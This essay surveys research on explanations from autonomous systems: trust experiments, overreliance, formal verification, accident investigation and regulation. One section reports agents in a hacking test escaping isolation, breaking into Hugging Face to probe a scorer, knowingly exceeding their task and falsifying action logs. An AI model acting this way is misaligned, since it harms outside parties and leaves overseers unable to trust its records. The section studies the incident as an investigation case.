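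Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations reduce trust. Contrastive explanations, which compare an action with an alternative, can also fail if the reader was wondering about something else. In one scenario with a pancake-making robot, the explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which is probably what a reader wondering about the robot's timing wanted to know.

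These results are evidence against the idea that any faithful explanation increases trust. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because the systems acted properly in every situation. A full explanation that makes people doubt a correct action moves their trust in the wrong direction, but the results don't show whether it would also help them catch a bad one. Stated trust was also a noisy measure. Of the 131 participants who passed the attention checks, Winikoff excluded 27 because their answers to a short and a long set of trust questions differed by at least two points out of ten.

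In the earlier survey about the phone assistant, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that stating a preference, such as that the bus was the quickest way home, multiplied the odds of people favouring an explanation by about 11. Stating a belief roughly doubled them. A designer who wrote explanations to please users would therefore be tempted to invent preferences for the many BDI agents that have none.

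### Good driving with bad reasons

A car's explanations can lower people's opinion of its driving even when the driving stays the same. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), participants judged a self-driving car that drove equally well each time but whose explanations had no errors, minor errors or major errors.

| Explanations | Comfort relying on the car | Preference for relying on it |
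|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.59 | 3.65 |
| Minor errors | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Major errors | 2.71 | 1.60 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 or less, so these drops are far larger than chance would produce. Confidence in the car's driving ability also fell. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), which uses the same three levels of error, found that the difficulty of the drive and the potential for harm affected people's judgments most when the errors were minor. When the errors were major, the errors themselves seemed to determine their judgments.

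Whether the loss of trust is justified depends on how the car works. If a modular car's explanation for slowing mentions a cyclist when there is only a bin at the roadside, its perception module has probably made a mistake that could matter at the next junction, so a passenger is right to be wary. In a vision-language-action model, the text may have little influence on the path, so the accuracy of the explanation is weaker evidence of how well the car drives. The passenger can't tell which kind of car she is in, and will probably judge the car's competence by the explanation either way.

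In a driving experiment that Winikoff cites, Omeiza and others found that people who got contrastive explanations didn't understand the car better than people who got ordinary ones, but they were significantly better at deciding who was responsible for a collision or near miss. The timing of explanations may also affect trust, and Kästner and colleagues list it among the influences that researchers still need to study.

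### When checking is worth the effort

In the driving experiments, people noticed that the explanations were wrong. In many other experiments, people either didn't notice or didn't act on what they noticed. Vasconcelos and colleagues review studies in which people and an AI were about equally good at a task. Equal ability matters because when the AI is much better, people can score well by accepting everything it suggests, so explanations can appear to help when they have only encouraged blind acceptance. In the evenly matched studies, explanations seemed to make people accept the AI's suggestions whether they were right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done alone.

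One explanation is that people are naturally inclined to go along with a machine that offers reasons. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people weigh up effort. Someone who receives a suggestion can accept it unchecked, check the explanation, or solve the problem alone. Accepting takes no work but risks a mistake. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and a right answer is worth *v* to the person, checking at a cost of *c* is worthwhile only when

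$$c < p \times v$$

and when checking is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

The study tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The explanation was the AI's path drawn on the maze, which crossed a wall when the AI was wrong.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the account predicts. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 seconds of effort to a participant and, for simplicity, that checking a suggestion or solving the task always gives the right answer. If a suggestion has a 20% chance of being wrong, accepting it unchecked loses the equivalent of 20 seconds on average.

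| Maze and help | Accept unchecked | Check | Solve alone | Easiest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no explanation | 20 | – | 5 | solve |
| Easy, drawn path | 20 | 4 | 5 | check |
| Hard, no explanation | 20 | – | 60 | accept |
| Hard, drawn path | 20 | 10 | 60 | check |
| Hard, path in words | 20 | 50 | 60 | accept |
| Hard, no explanation, four times the reward | 80 | – | 60 | solve |

The experiments mostly agreed with these predictions. In the first, with 340 people, drawn paths reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones, though the researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes too. The estimated reductions, in the units of the statistical model, were 0.16 on easy mazes, 0.92 on medium ones and 1.74 on hard ones. In the second experiment, some people got the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more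 wrong suggestions than people who saw the path drawn, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

A third experiment made mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero in that group, which had only 15 people. In a fourth, with 114 people, raising the bonus for each right answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In a final experiment, explanations were worth more money to the 76 participants when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

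This account fits many experiments in which explanations didn't help. In some, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In others, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed each ingredient's calories, which were as hard to verify as the total. In both cases the explanation saved people no work, so they had little reason to use it.

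This account is less successful at explaining experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers, because it implies that a useless explanation should leave behaviour unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that their written paths didn't increase overreliance, which suggests that the mere presence of an explanation doesn't persuade people. But they had deliberately removed features known to affect trust. For example, they avoided making the AI seem human and told participants that they could reject its "suggestions". A friendly commercial assistant that explained itself in fluent sentences might well increase overreliance.

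Designers can also force people to think, for instance by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, this reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Where an easy check exists, it seems a better solution because it also helps people accept correct answers. On the hard mazes, drawn paths increased overall accuracy.

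On this account, the hospital robot should give short explanations about things a nurse can see. She can check "I detected a person in the doorway" by looking. To check "the detour is slower", she would have to walk the detour or look up the state of every corridor, so she will probably believe the robot without checking.

### Do people and machines decide better together?

People who can overrule a machine often fail to improve on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better when the task was to create content.

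*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding new experiments and extracting the results with very little human involvement. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. Automated reading of papers may introduce its own errors, but the two estimates overlap and agree in direction.

Neither figure means that AI makes people worse at their jobs. A doctor who is right 70% of the time might reach 80% with a program that is right 85% of the time alone, and these comparisons would count that as a loss because the program does better by itself. The averages also don't isolate the effect of explanations, but they show how hard it is for a supervisor to tell right decisions from wrong ones, which an explanation would have to help with.

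Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with an AI tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI alone, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Someone who knows the task well can presumably tell which suggestions to reject. An explanation that leads a less skilled supervisor to step in more often could therefore make a good autonomous system perform worse.

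### Does it matter whether the explanation is true?

People's stated trust seems to depend on whether an explanation looks right. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), misleading explanations of wrong answers kept trust almost as high as ordinary explanations did. The car's false explanations reduced trust, probably because people could compare them with the road. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. A false explanation that contradicts nothing people can see will therefore earn as much trust as a true one.

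Even checking an explanation doesn't always help. Suppose the robot stops because of the coat but says, "I'm waiting because the corridor is busy." If the corridor is busy, the nurse sees that the statement is true and trusts the robot a little more, although its image software is still at fault. An explanation can expose an error in a decision like this only if it mentions the factor that caused the error.

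The maze experiments can't test whether faithfulness improves calibrated trust, because a drawn path proves the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, even if the AI guessed it and found the path afterwards. Users can check some explanations from autonomous systems in the same way. When a travel agent program rejects a flight because it lands at 15:10 and the meeting is at 15:00, the user can confirm that the flight is too late without knowing how the program reached its decision. Faithfulness adds little to calibrated trust in such cases, but it adds much more when the user can't verify the decision, as when a lender's program estimates that an applicant will default in three years.

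Developers and users have different reasons to want explanations. Kästner and colleagues distinguish a developer's interest in getting more people to use a product from society's interest in having reliable products that people trust appropriately. Plausible explanations can probably raise a poor system's trust ratings, and faithful ones can probably lower them, so customer satisfaction alone gives the system's developer little reason to provide faithful ones.

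## Do explanations help to test systems and investigate accidents?

Engineers, safety certifiers and accident investigators need evidence to justify their confidence in a system, however users feel about it. A false explanation that satisfies a customer can still lead an engineer to examine the wrong part of the machine.

### Checking an agent's reasons

Suppose two hospital robots each drive into an occupied doorway once during testing. The first failed to detect the person, and the second detected her and went ahead anyway. A test that counts collisions gives both robots the same score, although the first needs better image software and the second needs different rules. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out the second fault, because the testers may never have created a situation in which the robot would knowingly hit someone.

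If the robots are BDI agents, their beliefs and choices are data that another program can inspect. An engineer can then write a requirement about both:

$$\Box\,\neg\bigl(\text{chooses}(a) \wedge \text{believes}(\text{harmful}(a))\bigr)$$

The square means "at every moment", so the agent must never choose an action *a* while believing that *a* is harmful.

*Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) describes how Fisher's group checks requirements about what an agent believes and chooses, using a tool that runs the agent's actual code. Where the code could take more than one branch, the tool follows one, then backs up and tries the others, while a monitor checks for violations. Ordinary testing covers only some of these branches. If a choice depends on 20 yes-or-no beliefs, there are over a million combinations, and 10,000 tests would cover less than 1% of them.

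One of Fisher's examples is a care robot that must always try to wake a person when it believes there is a fire. Another is an agent that ranks human life above animals and animals above property. If the agent's chosen action violates one of these concerns, every other available action must violate one at least as serious. Suppose a failing drone can land on a crowded road, a field of sheep or an empty greenhouse. Choosing the field violates the requirement, because landing on the greenhouse would damage only property. If the road is the only alternative, the field is acceptable.

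Engineers get this benefit from explicit reasons even if the robot never explains itself. The same stored reasons can also be used in explanations. Fisher calls this "Explainability for Free", although selecting and wording the reasons takes the work described earlier.

### Outside the proof

The care robot could leave someone asleep in a burning house without violating its requirement. If its smoke detector is broken, it doesn't believe there is a fire. If its loudspeaker is broken, it tries to wake her and fails.

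In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) consider strong verification essential for high-level choices but accept that it might not be possible for low-level decisions such as image classification. The proof therefore has the same gap as a BDI agent's explanations. It can show that the hospital robot never enters a doorway it believes is occupied, but not that the robot will recognise a person standing there.

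Proofs also depend on assumptions about the robot's surroundings, for example that automatic doors open within ten seconds. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, turn such assumptions into monitors that run alongside the robot. If a door takes longer, the monitor alerts the agent that the proof no longer guarantees its behaviour, though the robot isn't necessarily dangerous. Fisher et al. add that whether an agent reports its reasons truthfully also needs to be verified. An agent could make every choice correctly and still give false reasons because a programmer wrote a faulty sentence template.

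Somebody also has to define "harmful". If the definition covers collisions but not blocking a fire exit, the robot can pass the check and still block one.

According to Winfield and colleagues, certifiers need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system. They may also need the source code, the materials to repeat the tests and, for a learning system, details of where its training data came from. Most of this evidence concerns the system's design, so explanations of single decisions can only supplement it.

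### Finding faults sooner

An explanation can save an engineer time by narrowing the search for a fault. Suppose the hospital robot keeps stopping for no visible reason, and the fault is equally likely to be in the image software, the rules or the planner. Each takes two hours to examine. An engineer who examines them in random order needs four hours on average to find the fault. If the robot truthfully reports that it detected a person, she starts with the image software and needs two. If it wrongly reports a fault in the planner, she wastes two hours there and needs five on average, an hour more than with no explanation.

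The clearest experimental support comes from the Java tool that Koeman and colleagues mention, which helped programmers find faults faster. Engineers who work on an agent's rules could plausibly benefit in a similar way, but the result is little evidence of a benefit for neural networks, which have no faulty line of code for such a tool to find.

### What the Uber car took the pedestrian to be

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

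Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it didn't recognise in time that she was moving into the car's lane. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed its response for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard.

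The record showed investigators the sequence of labels. To understand why the changes in label mattered, they also had to know how the software predicted paths, and that its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Someone with only the labels might have concluded that Uber needed a better classifier. A faithful explanation, such as "The software predicted no collision because it had discarded this object's earlier positions", would have pointed directly to the design flaw. But the investigators found the flaw without one, because they had months to work and could learn from Uber how its software operated.

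Investigators didn't need an explanation of why the classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, because any classifier will sometimes be wrong and a safe car has to cope with that. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Even a perfect explanation of the software's decisions would not have included her distraction.

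### A flight recorder for robots

The proposed "ethical black box" would be a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield and colleagues consider it essential, and their draft standard describes five levels of transparency for accident investigators. The table applies these levels to an invented accident in which the hospital robot drives into a nurse.

| Level | What the robot's maker provides | What an investigator could learn |
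|---|---|---|
| 1 | Playback of the robot's surroundings | The nurse was standing in the doorway |
| 2 | Time-stamped sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs | The camera was working, and nobody had ordered the robot forward |
| 3 | High-level decisions, logged in a standard format | The robot decided to enter the doorway |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | It believed that the doorway was empty |
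| 5 | Tools for displaying the log | The same facts, with less effort |

A level 4 record lets an investigator distinguish a false belief from a bad rule. With a level 3 record, the investigator might find the same answer by running the stored camera picture through the image software again, if the maker had kept the right version. The recorded reason saves that work but requires access to parts of the control software that outsiders can't normally reach.

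Some robots don't need to record their reasons. For an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, Winfield and colleagues stop at level 3, which doesn't include reasons, because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. An investigator who knows its design can probably infer the reason from the decision. Inferring the reason is much harder with a language-model agent, which can pursue a goal in ways its developer never specified.

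### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish why. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought.

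METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had found another way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they would have passed if they had submitted the answers they already had.

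This mistake, like the robot's belief that a coat was a person, explains behaviour that otherwise makes little sense. A record of actions alone would show agents that already had usable answers breaking into a company to look for something else. Investigators found the mistaken belief in the agents' reasoning and messages.

The evidence about individual motives is rougher. METR used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The software labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so most had both motives. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully and often found the two motives hard to separate. The scorer was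 probably the most common main motive, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

The reasoning also shows that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fisher's method can rule out such knowing violations in a BDI agent before anyone uses the agent, but investigators could only look for them in these agents' written reasoning afterwards.

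### How far METR trusted the text

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the log of its actions show something other than what really happened. Investigators usually expect such a log to be more reliable than an agent's account of its reasons. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

METR found no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. But reasoning can be unfaithful even if it hasn't been manipulated, and METR couldn't edit the text and rerun the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

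Investigators could still compare what the agents wrote with what they did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information about the scorer, which fits the motive they described. An agent that coordinated much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the search there turned up nothing useful. This also fits that motive, although METR notes that the agent may have run out of budget.

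The amount of text was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident had also run on Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents it used for the reading had misled it.

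Investigators also need to know how complete a record is. METR's early set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR discovered the successful tampering only after OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. Readers of the published report see less of the record than METR did, because OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase the others.

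The agents' reasons don't explain why they were so willing to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The August inquiry didn't cover those questions. Given Yan and Hewitt's results, the agents' reasoning would probably be a poor source of answers, and investigators would need training records.

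### What a claimant has to prove

To decide who is liable, a court may need less detail about the machine and more about the people around it. According to *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, an injured person who sues the producer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If they sue the user, they generally have to prove that the user's fault or breach of duty caused the harm.

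A faithful explanation of the accident can help to prove causation. If it shows that the hospital robot hit the nurse because it classified the doorway as empty, her lawyer knows to examine the image software. But a single mistake doesn't necessarily make a product defective. The court may also need to know how often the whole fleet fails and whether the maker trained the robot for hospital corridors, and an explanation of one decision doesn't include those facts.

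Courts may also ask what explanations the user received before and during the accident. Whether a safety operator neglected her duty depends partly on what she had learned about the car's limits, what warnings it gave her and whether she could override it. A recorder should therefore store both the reasons for a system's actions and the explanations it gave users, since a misleading explanation could have contributed to the accident.

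A court can sometimes decide a case without reconstructing the machine's reasoning. Some countries hold users strictly liable for harm caused by their motor vehicles, so the claimant only has to prove the harm and its cause. In a discrimination case, the legal question may be whether the outcomes violated people's rights, and answering it requires evidence about many decisions.

Buiten and colleagues don't want producers to escape liability by saying that nobody knows why their AI did something. They suggest that a claimant could have a stronger case that a product was defective if the producer could reasonably have chosen a more explainable design. That would give producers a financial reason to avoid unnecessary opacity. A court would still have to judge whether the alternative was reasonable, including how much worse it would have performed. In a robot's image software, worse performance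 could itself cause accidents.

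## When do laws and standards demand an explanation, and how do they weigh its cost?

After an accident, a court may compare the costs and benefits of a more explainable design to decide whether the producer should have chosen it. Legislators and standards bodies have to make this comparison in advance, for systems as different as a music recommender and a care robot. Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to do this.

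### What the law asks of people

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) start with human decision-makers, who don't have to explain everything because explaining takes time they could spend on something else. For example, a newly qualified doctor has to justify her diagnoses to a senior colleague, but an experienced one usually doesn't, since she makes fewer mistakes and her time is worth more to patients.

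They find that people generally owe an explanation when three conditions hold:

1. The decision affected somebody other than the person who made it.
2. Knowing that it was wrong would be useful, for example because somebody could pay compensation or decide differently next time.
3. There is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as unreliable information, a baffling outcome or a decision-maker with a motive to cheat.

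The conditions for demanding an explanation are matters of degree, so weaker grounds for suspicion may be enough after a serious injury. US law applies these conditions unevenly, partly for historical reasons. For example, a judge has to explain a criminal sentence, but a jury cannot be made to explain why it believed a witness.

When the law requires an explanation, the explanation usually has to show whether a particular factor affected the outcome, and how. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that engineers can generally show this for a machine by changing one input and running the system again, without revealing how it works inside. This is harder when the factor isn't one of the system's inputs. To test whether a face-recognition system treats women differently, a tester needs two faces that differ only in gender. A lender that wants to check whether its model uses a proxy for race has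 to collect data on race.

They recommend that, for now, machines meet a standard similar to the one people meet. Requiring a toaster to explain why it determined that the bread was ready might stop a company from making the toaster at all. But society might accept a slightly less accurate loan program to be able to check that it doesn't discriminate.

The third condition is the weakest part of this method. A refused borrower sees only her own refusal, so she may have no grounds for suspicion until she gets the explanation. In US employment and housing cases, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes one group can be enough to make the decision-maker explain itself, but somebody first has to collect figures on many applicants.

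### Seven costs and a sliding scale

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, propose choosing the level of explanation while designing the system. The designer first describes the context, meaning who will receive the explanation, how much harm the system could do, what the law requires and whether users or certifiers need explanations for practical reasons. The designer then reviews the available technical methods and finally picks the level at which the benefits most exceed the costs. More potential harm generally justifies more explanation.

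They list seven costs, including design work, lost accuracy and storage. They illustrate lost accuracy with money laundering. By one estimate, criminal transfers make up 1–2% of world GDP, and the authorities seize less than 1% of them. Banks cite explainability as one reason they don't use better detection software, so a strict requirement to explain decisions could let a lot of criminal money through.

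Another drawback of an explanation is that it commits whoever gives it to applying the same reason in later cases. If a lender tells one applicant that it refused her because she had changed jobs twice in a year, the lender will find it awkward to approve the next applicant who has done the same, even if his case is different in other ways.

Logs can also conflict with privacy. An automatic passport gate in Europe generally shouldn't store data about the faces it compares, so a traveller it rejects can't find out why, and nobody can easily check whether it rejects people with dark skin more often.

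### A playlist and a care robot

Suppose a music recommender plays a song a listener dislikes. She can skip it, she needs no compensation, and one bad song hardly suggests a fault, so under Doshi-Velez and colleagues' conditions the service doesn't have to explain its choice. She probably doesn't want an explanation either, because the studies Sarkar cites found that people understood media recommenders well enough without one.

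By contrast, a musician whose songs suddenly vanish from the recommendations can meet all three conditions. She loses income, the service could correct a mistake, and it may have a motive to favour songs on which it pays lower royalties.

They also hold if a care robot fails to remind a patient about her medicine and she falls ill, but not on an ordinary morning when it brings her breakfast. The robot can explain the missed reminder only if it kept the relevant data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people can usually give their reasons later without having planned to, whereas a machine stores only what its designers decide it should. The robot therefore has to keep records on ordinary mornings too, before anybody suspects a mistake.

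Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring each cost as low, medium or high. The scores in this table are illustrative.

| Cost of explaining | Music recommender | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the explainer | Low: "you often play cello music" | High: several components need explainers |
| Less accurate decisions | Low | Medium |
| Creating and storing logs | Medium: millions of trivial choices | High: video of somebody's home |
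| Revealing trade secrets | High: the ranking is the product | Medium |
| Weakening security | High: promoters could manipulate the ranking | Medium: an intruder could learn how to stop it |
| Limiting later decisions | Low | Medium: the patient expects consistency |
| Delaying new products | Medium | Medium |

The robot's costs are at least as high overall as the recommender's, but a mistake by the robot could injure or kill someone. The robot should therefore answer the patient's questions and keep a log for investigators, while the recommender needs only a short general description of how it chooses songs. Both methods lead to roughly this result.

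The scores don't decide closer cases, since there is no rule for weighing one "high" against three "mediums". A company that fills in the table itself can also exaggerate the value of its trade secrets. Beaudouin and colleagues suggest that an independent body review the assessments of risky systems, which would reduce such exaggeration.

### What an explanation gives away

Publishing a program's source code would reveal trade secrets and, for a learned model, explain very little. Beaudouin and colleagues think investigators of a serious accident will need the code anyway. For most other purposes, a company can keep the code secret and still say which factors affected a decision. They add that too much disclosure could hurt small competitors more than large ones.

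However, a rival may be able to copy a model from its explanations. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of 20 facts about the applicant. A rival who sees only the scores can work out the formula from 21 well-chosen applications. If the lender also states how many points one more unit of each fact would add, one application is enough. A neural network has no single set of weights to read off, so copying it takes many more queries, but detailed explanations still reveal more per query than scores do.

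It isn't clear how often explanations lead to copying or an attack. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, knew of no documented case. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not know that somebody has copied its model. The lender can reduce the risk by naming the main factors without exact amounts and by limiting how many applications one person can submit.

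Applicants can also exploit a rule once they know it. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with less than £500 in the bank on the day they apply. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 would default. The rule excludes 60 of them, along with 90 people who would have repaid. The lender then publishes the rule, and half the people it would have refused borrow £500 from a friend for a day. The lender now approves 30 more people who default and 45 more who repay. If the lender loses £2,000 on each default and earns £200 on each repaid loan, publishing the rule costs it £51,000.

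Publishing a rule about total debt would do less damage, because people who respond by paying off their debts really become safer borrowers. The damage from disclosure therefore depends on whether people can change a factor without changing what it is supposed to measure. Beaudouin and colleagues accept that fraud detectors need secrecy for this reason. They also describe an EU regulation that requires online marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters of their rankings well enough to help businesses improve how they present their goods. The regulation doesn't require them to reveal details that would let someone manipulate the results.

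Developers of language models have similar worries about revealing raw chains of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought and named competitive advantage among its reasons. The concern is realistic, since in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller models much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples that its R1 model had helped to produce.

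This secrecy can hurt users, because a summary may leave out a warning sign. A developer can limit the harm by showing the raw text to outside investigators in confidence, as OpenAI did for METR.

### Can a requirement hurt customers?

Even if explanations cost nothing to produce and gave nothing away, requiring them could change how companies compete. Mohammadi and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of two firms that sell a product based on AI decisions, such as insurance. Apart from a fixed amount that is the same for both firms, a customer values a firm's product at

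$$\theta q - p - t(1-\xi)\,|x-e|$$

Here *q* is the product's quality, θ is how much she cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The amount of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The distance |x − e| measures how far the firm's kind of explanation is from the kind that suits her, and *t* is how much a mismatch bothers her.

One insurer might list the factors behind a premium, while the other tells customers what they would have to change to lower it. If both explain only partially, each approach suits some customers better, and those customers will pay extra to stay with their insurer. If both explain fully, every customer is satisfied with either explanation, so the insurers can compete only on quality and price.

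The table applies the 2022 model's equations to an invented market in which *t* is £144, the insurers offer equal quality, and each spends £1 on quality per person in the market.

| Amount of explanation required | Price | Each firm's profit per person in the market | Average gain to a customer, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £144 | £71 | – |
| Half | £72 | £35 | £90 |
| Nine-tenths | £14.40 | £6.20 | £162 |
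| Full | £0 | −£1 | firms leave the market |

Requiring a full explanation hurts everyone in this example, because competition drives the price to zero, neither firm can recover what it spent on quality, and nobody can buy insurance. But customers benefit from more explanation up to the point where the firms start to lose money, at about 98.6% of a full explanation. The example therefore gives regulators a reason to stop short of requiring every detail, but little reason to drop the requirement altogether. Mohammadi and colleagues find that a mandatory rule generally leaves society at least as well off as an optional one if regulators choose the level of explanation well.

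The limit is much lower if both firms use the same kind of explanation. With the same values for *t* and the cost of quality, the model has a stable outcome only up to 44% of a full explanation. Above 44%, it doesn't predict what the firms would do, which is weaker evidence of harm than a prediction that they would leave.

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025) later published a revised model under nearly the same title. They judge policies by their effect on customers and account for the AI's accuracy. In this version, flexible rules work better than either full transparency or no regulation. According to Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, an article from the university where the research began, customers may prefer less than a full explanation because limiting explanations encourages firms to offer better products.

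The 2022 model depends on strong assumptions. It has only two firms, every customer buys from one of them while they stay in business, and customers always like more explanation. In the model, explanations are also free, don't reduce accuracy and don't help anyone copy the product. The results come from equations and simulations, not from real market data.

In the model, an explanation is also something a customer enjoys. This leaves out the refused applicant who uses an explanation to correct a mistake, and the investigator who uses one to prevent the next accident. The model may be a useful warning about products that people can choose between, but it has little bearing on a care robot that injures someone, or on a public authority that people can't leave for a competitor.

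### Five audiences and six levels

The IEEE 7001 standard describes what a system can offer to each of five audiences, at levels from 0 (nothing) to 5 (the most anyone can achieve). It leaves the choice of level to the designer and doesn't quantify the cost of explanations. The table gives examples from the 2021 draft that Winfield and colleagues describe.

| Audience | Example of a lower level | Example of a higher level |
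|---|---|---|
| Users | Level 1: a manual | Level 3: answers to "why did you just do that?" |
| General public and bystanders | Level 1: the system makes clear that it is a machine | Level 2: people can see where its sensors are and learn what it records |
| Safety certifiers | Level 2: a description of the system and how its maker tested it | Level 3: a simulation of the system |
| Accident investigators | Level 2: a log of sensor readings, commands and movements | Level 4: a log that includes reasons for decisions |
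| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 2: an assessment of ethical risks | Level 4: complete records of how the company managed quality and ethical risks |

Most of this is general information about a system or its maker, and the investigators' logs are records. Only a few levels require a reason for a single decision. At level 4 for users, a robot also has to answer questions about the future, such as "What would you do if I fell down?" A patient nervous about a care robot might find such answers more helpful than an account of what it has just done. The draft leaves level 5 for users undefined.

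Designers are supposed to choose the levels by assessing the harm the system could do. A music recommender might need only a manual, while a care robot might need level 4 for both users and investigators. The designers of the imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, for example, have to write down why it doesn't need the higher levels, which makes it harder to leave out an explanation without thinking about it.

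The standard is voluntary, and its minimum is very low. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, and a manual can be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that a company should state the level its product reaches for each audience, rather than just calling it compliant. They also require the information to be honest, so an invented reason wouldn't count at any level.

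### What the law requires now

Binding rules ask for different things, and a company can satisfy many of them without explaining any particular decision.

| Rule | What a company has to provide | Type |
|---|---|---|
| US lending rules | The principal reasons for refusing a loan | Explanation of one decision |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | How it used somebody's data to reach an automated decision | Explanation of one decision |
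| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system's operation | Record |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that help the organisation using the system to interpret its output | General information |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that somebody is dealing with an AI | General information |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Explanation of one decision |
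| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | A time-stamped list of events in the car | Record |

The US lending rule is older than modern AI and applies whether or not a program made the decision. France's Digital Republic Act goes further for public authorities by giving people a right to learn which parameters an algorithm used and how much weight each had.

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this right required a general description or an explanation of the individual decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025 in a case about the credit-rating company Dun and Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

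The court decided that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can produce this kind of narrow, testable statement for an opaque model by running it again with different data. A plausible but false reason wouldn't meet the requirement, because the explanation must describe what was actually applied.

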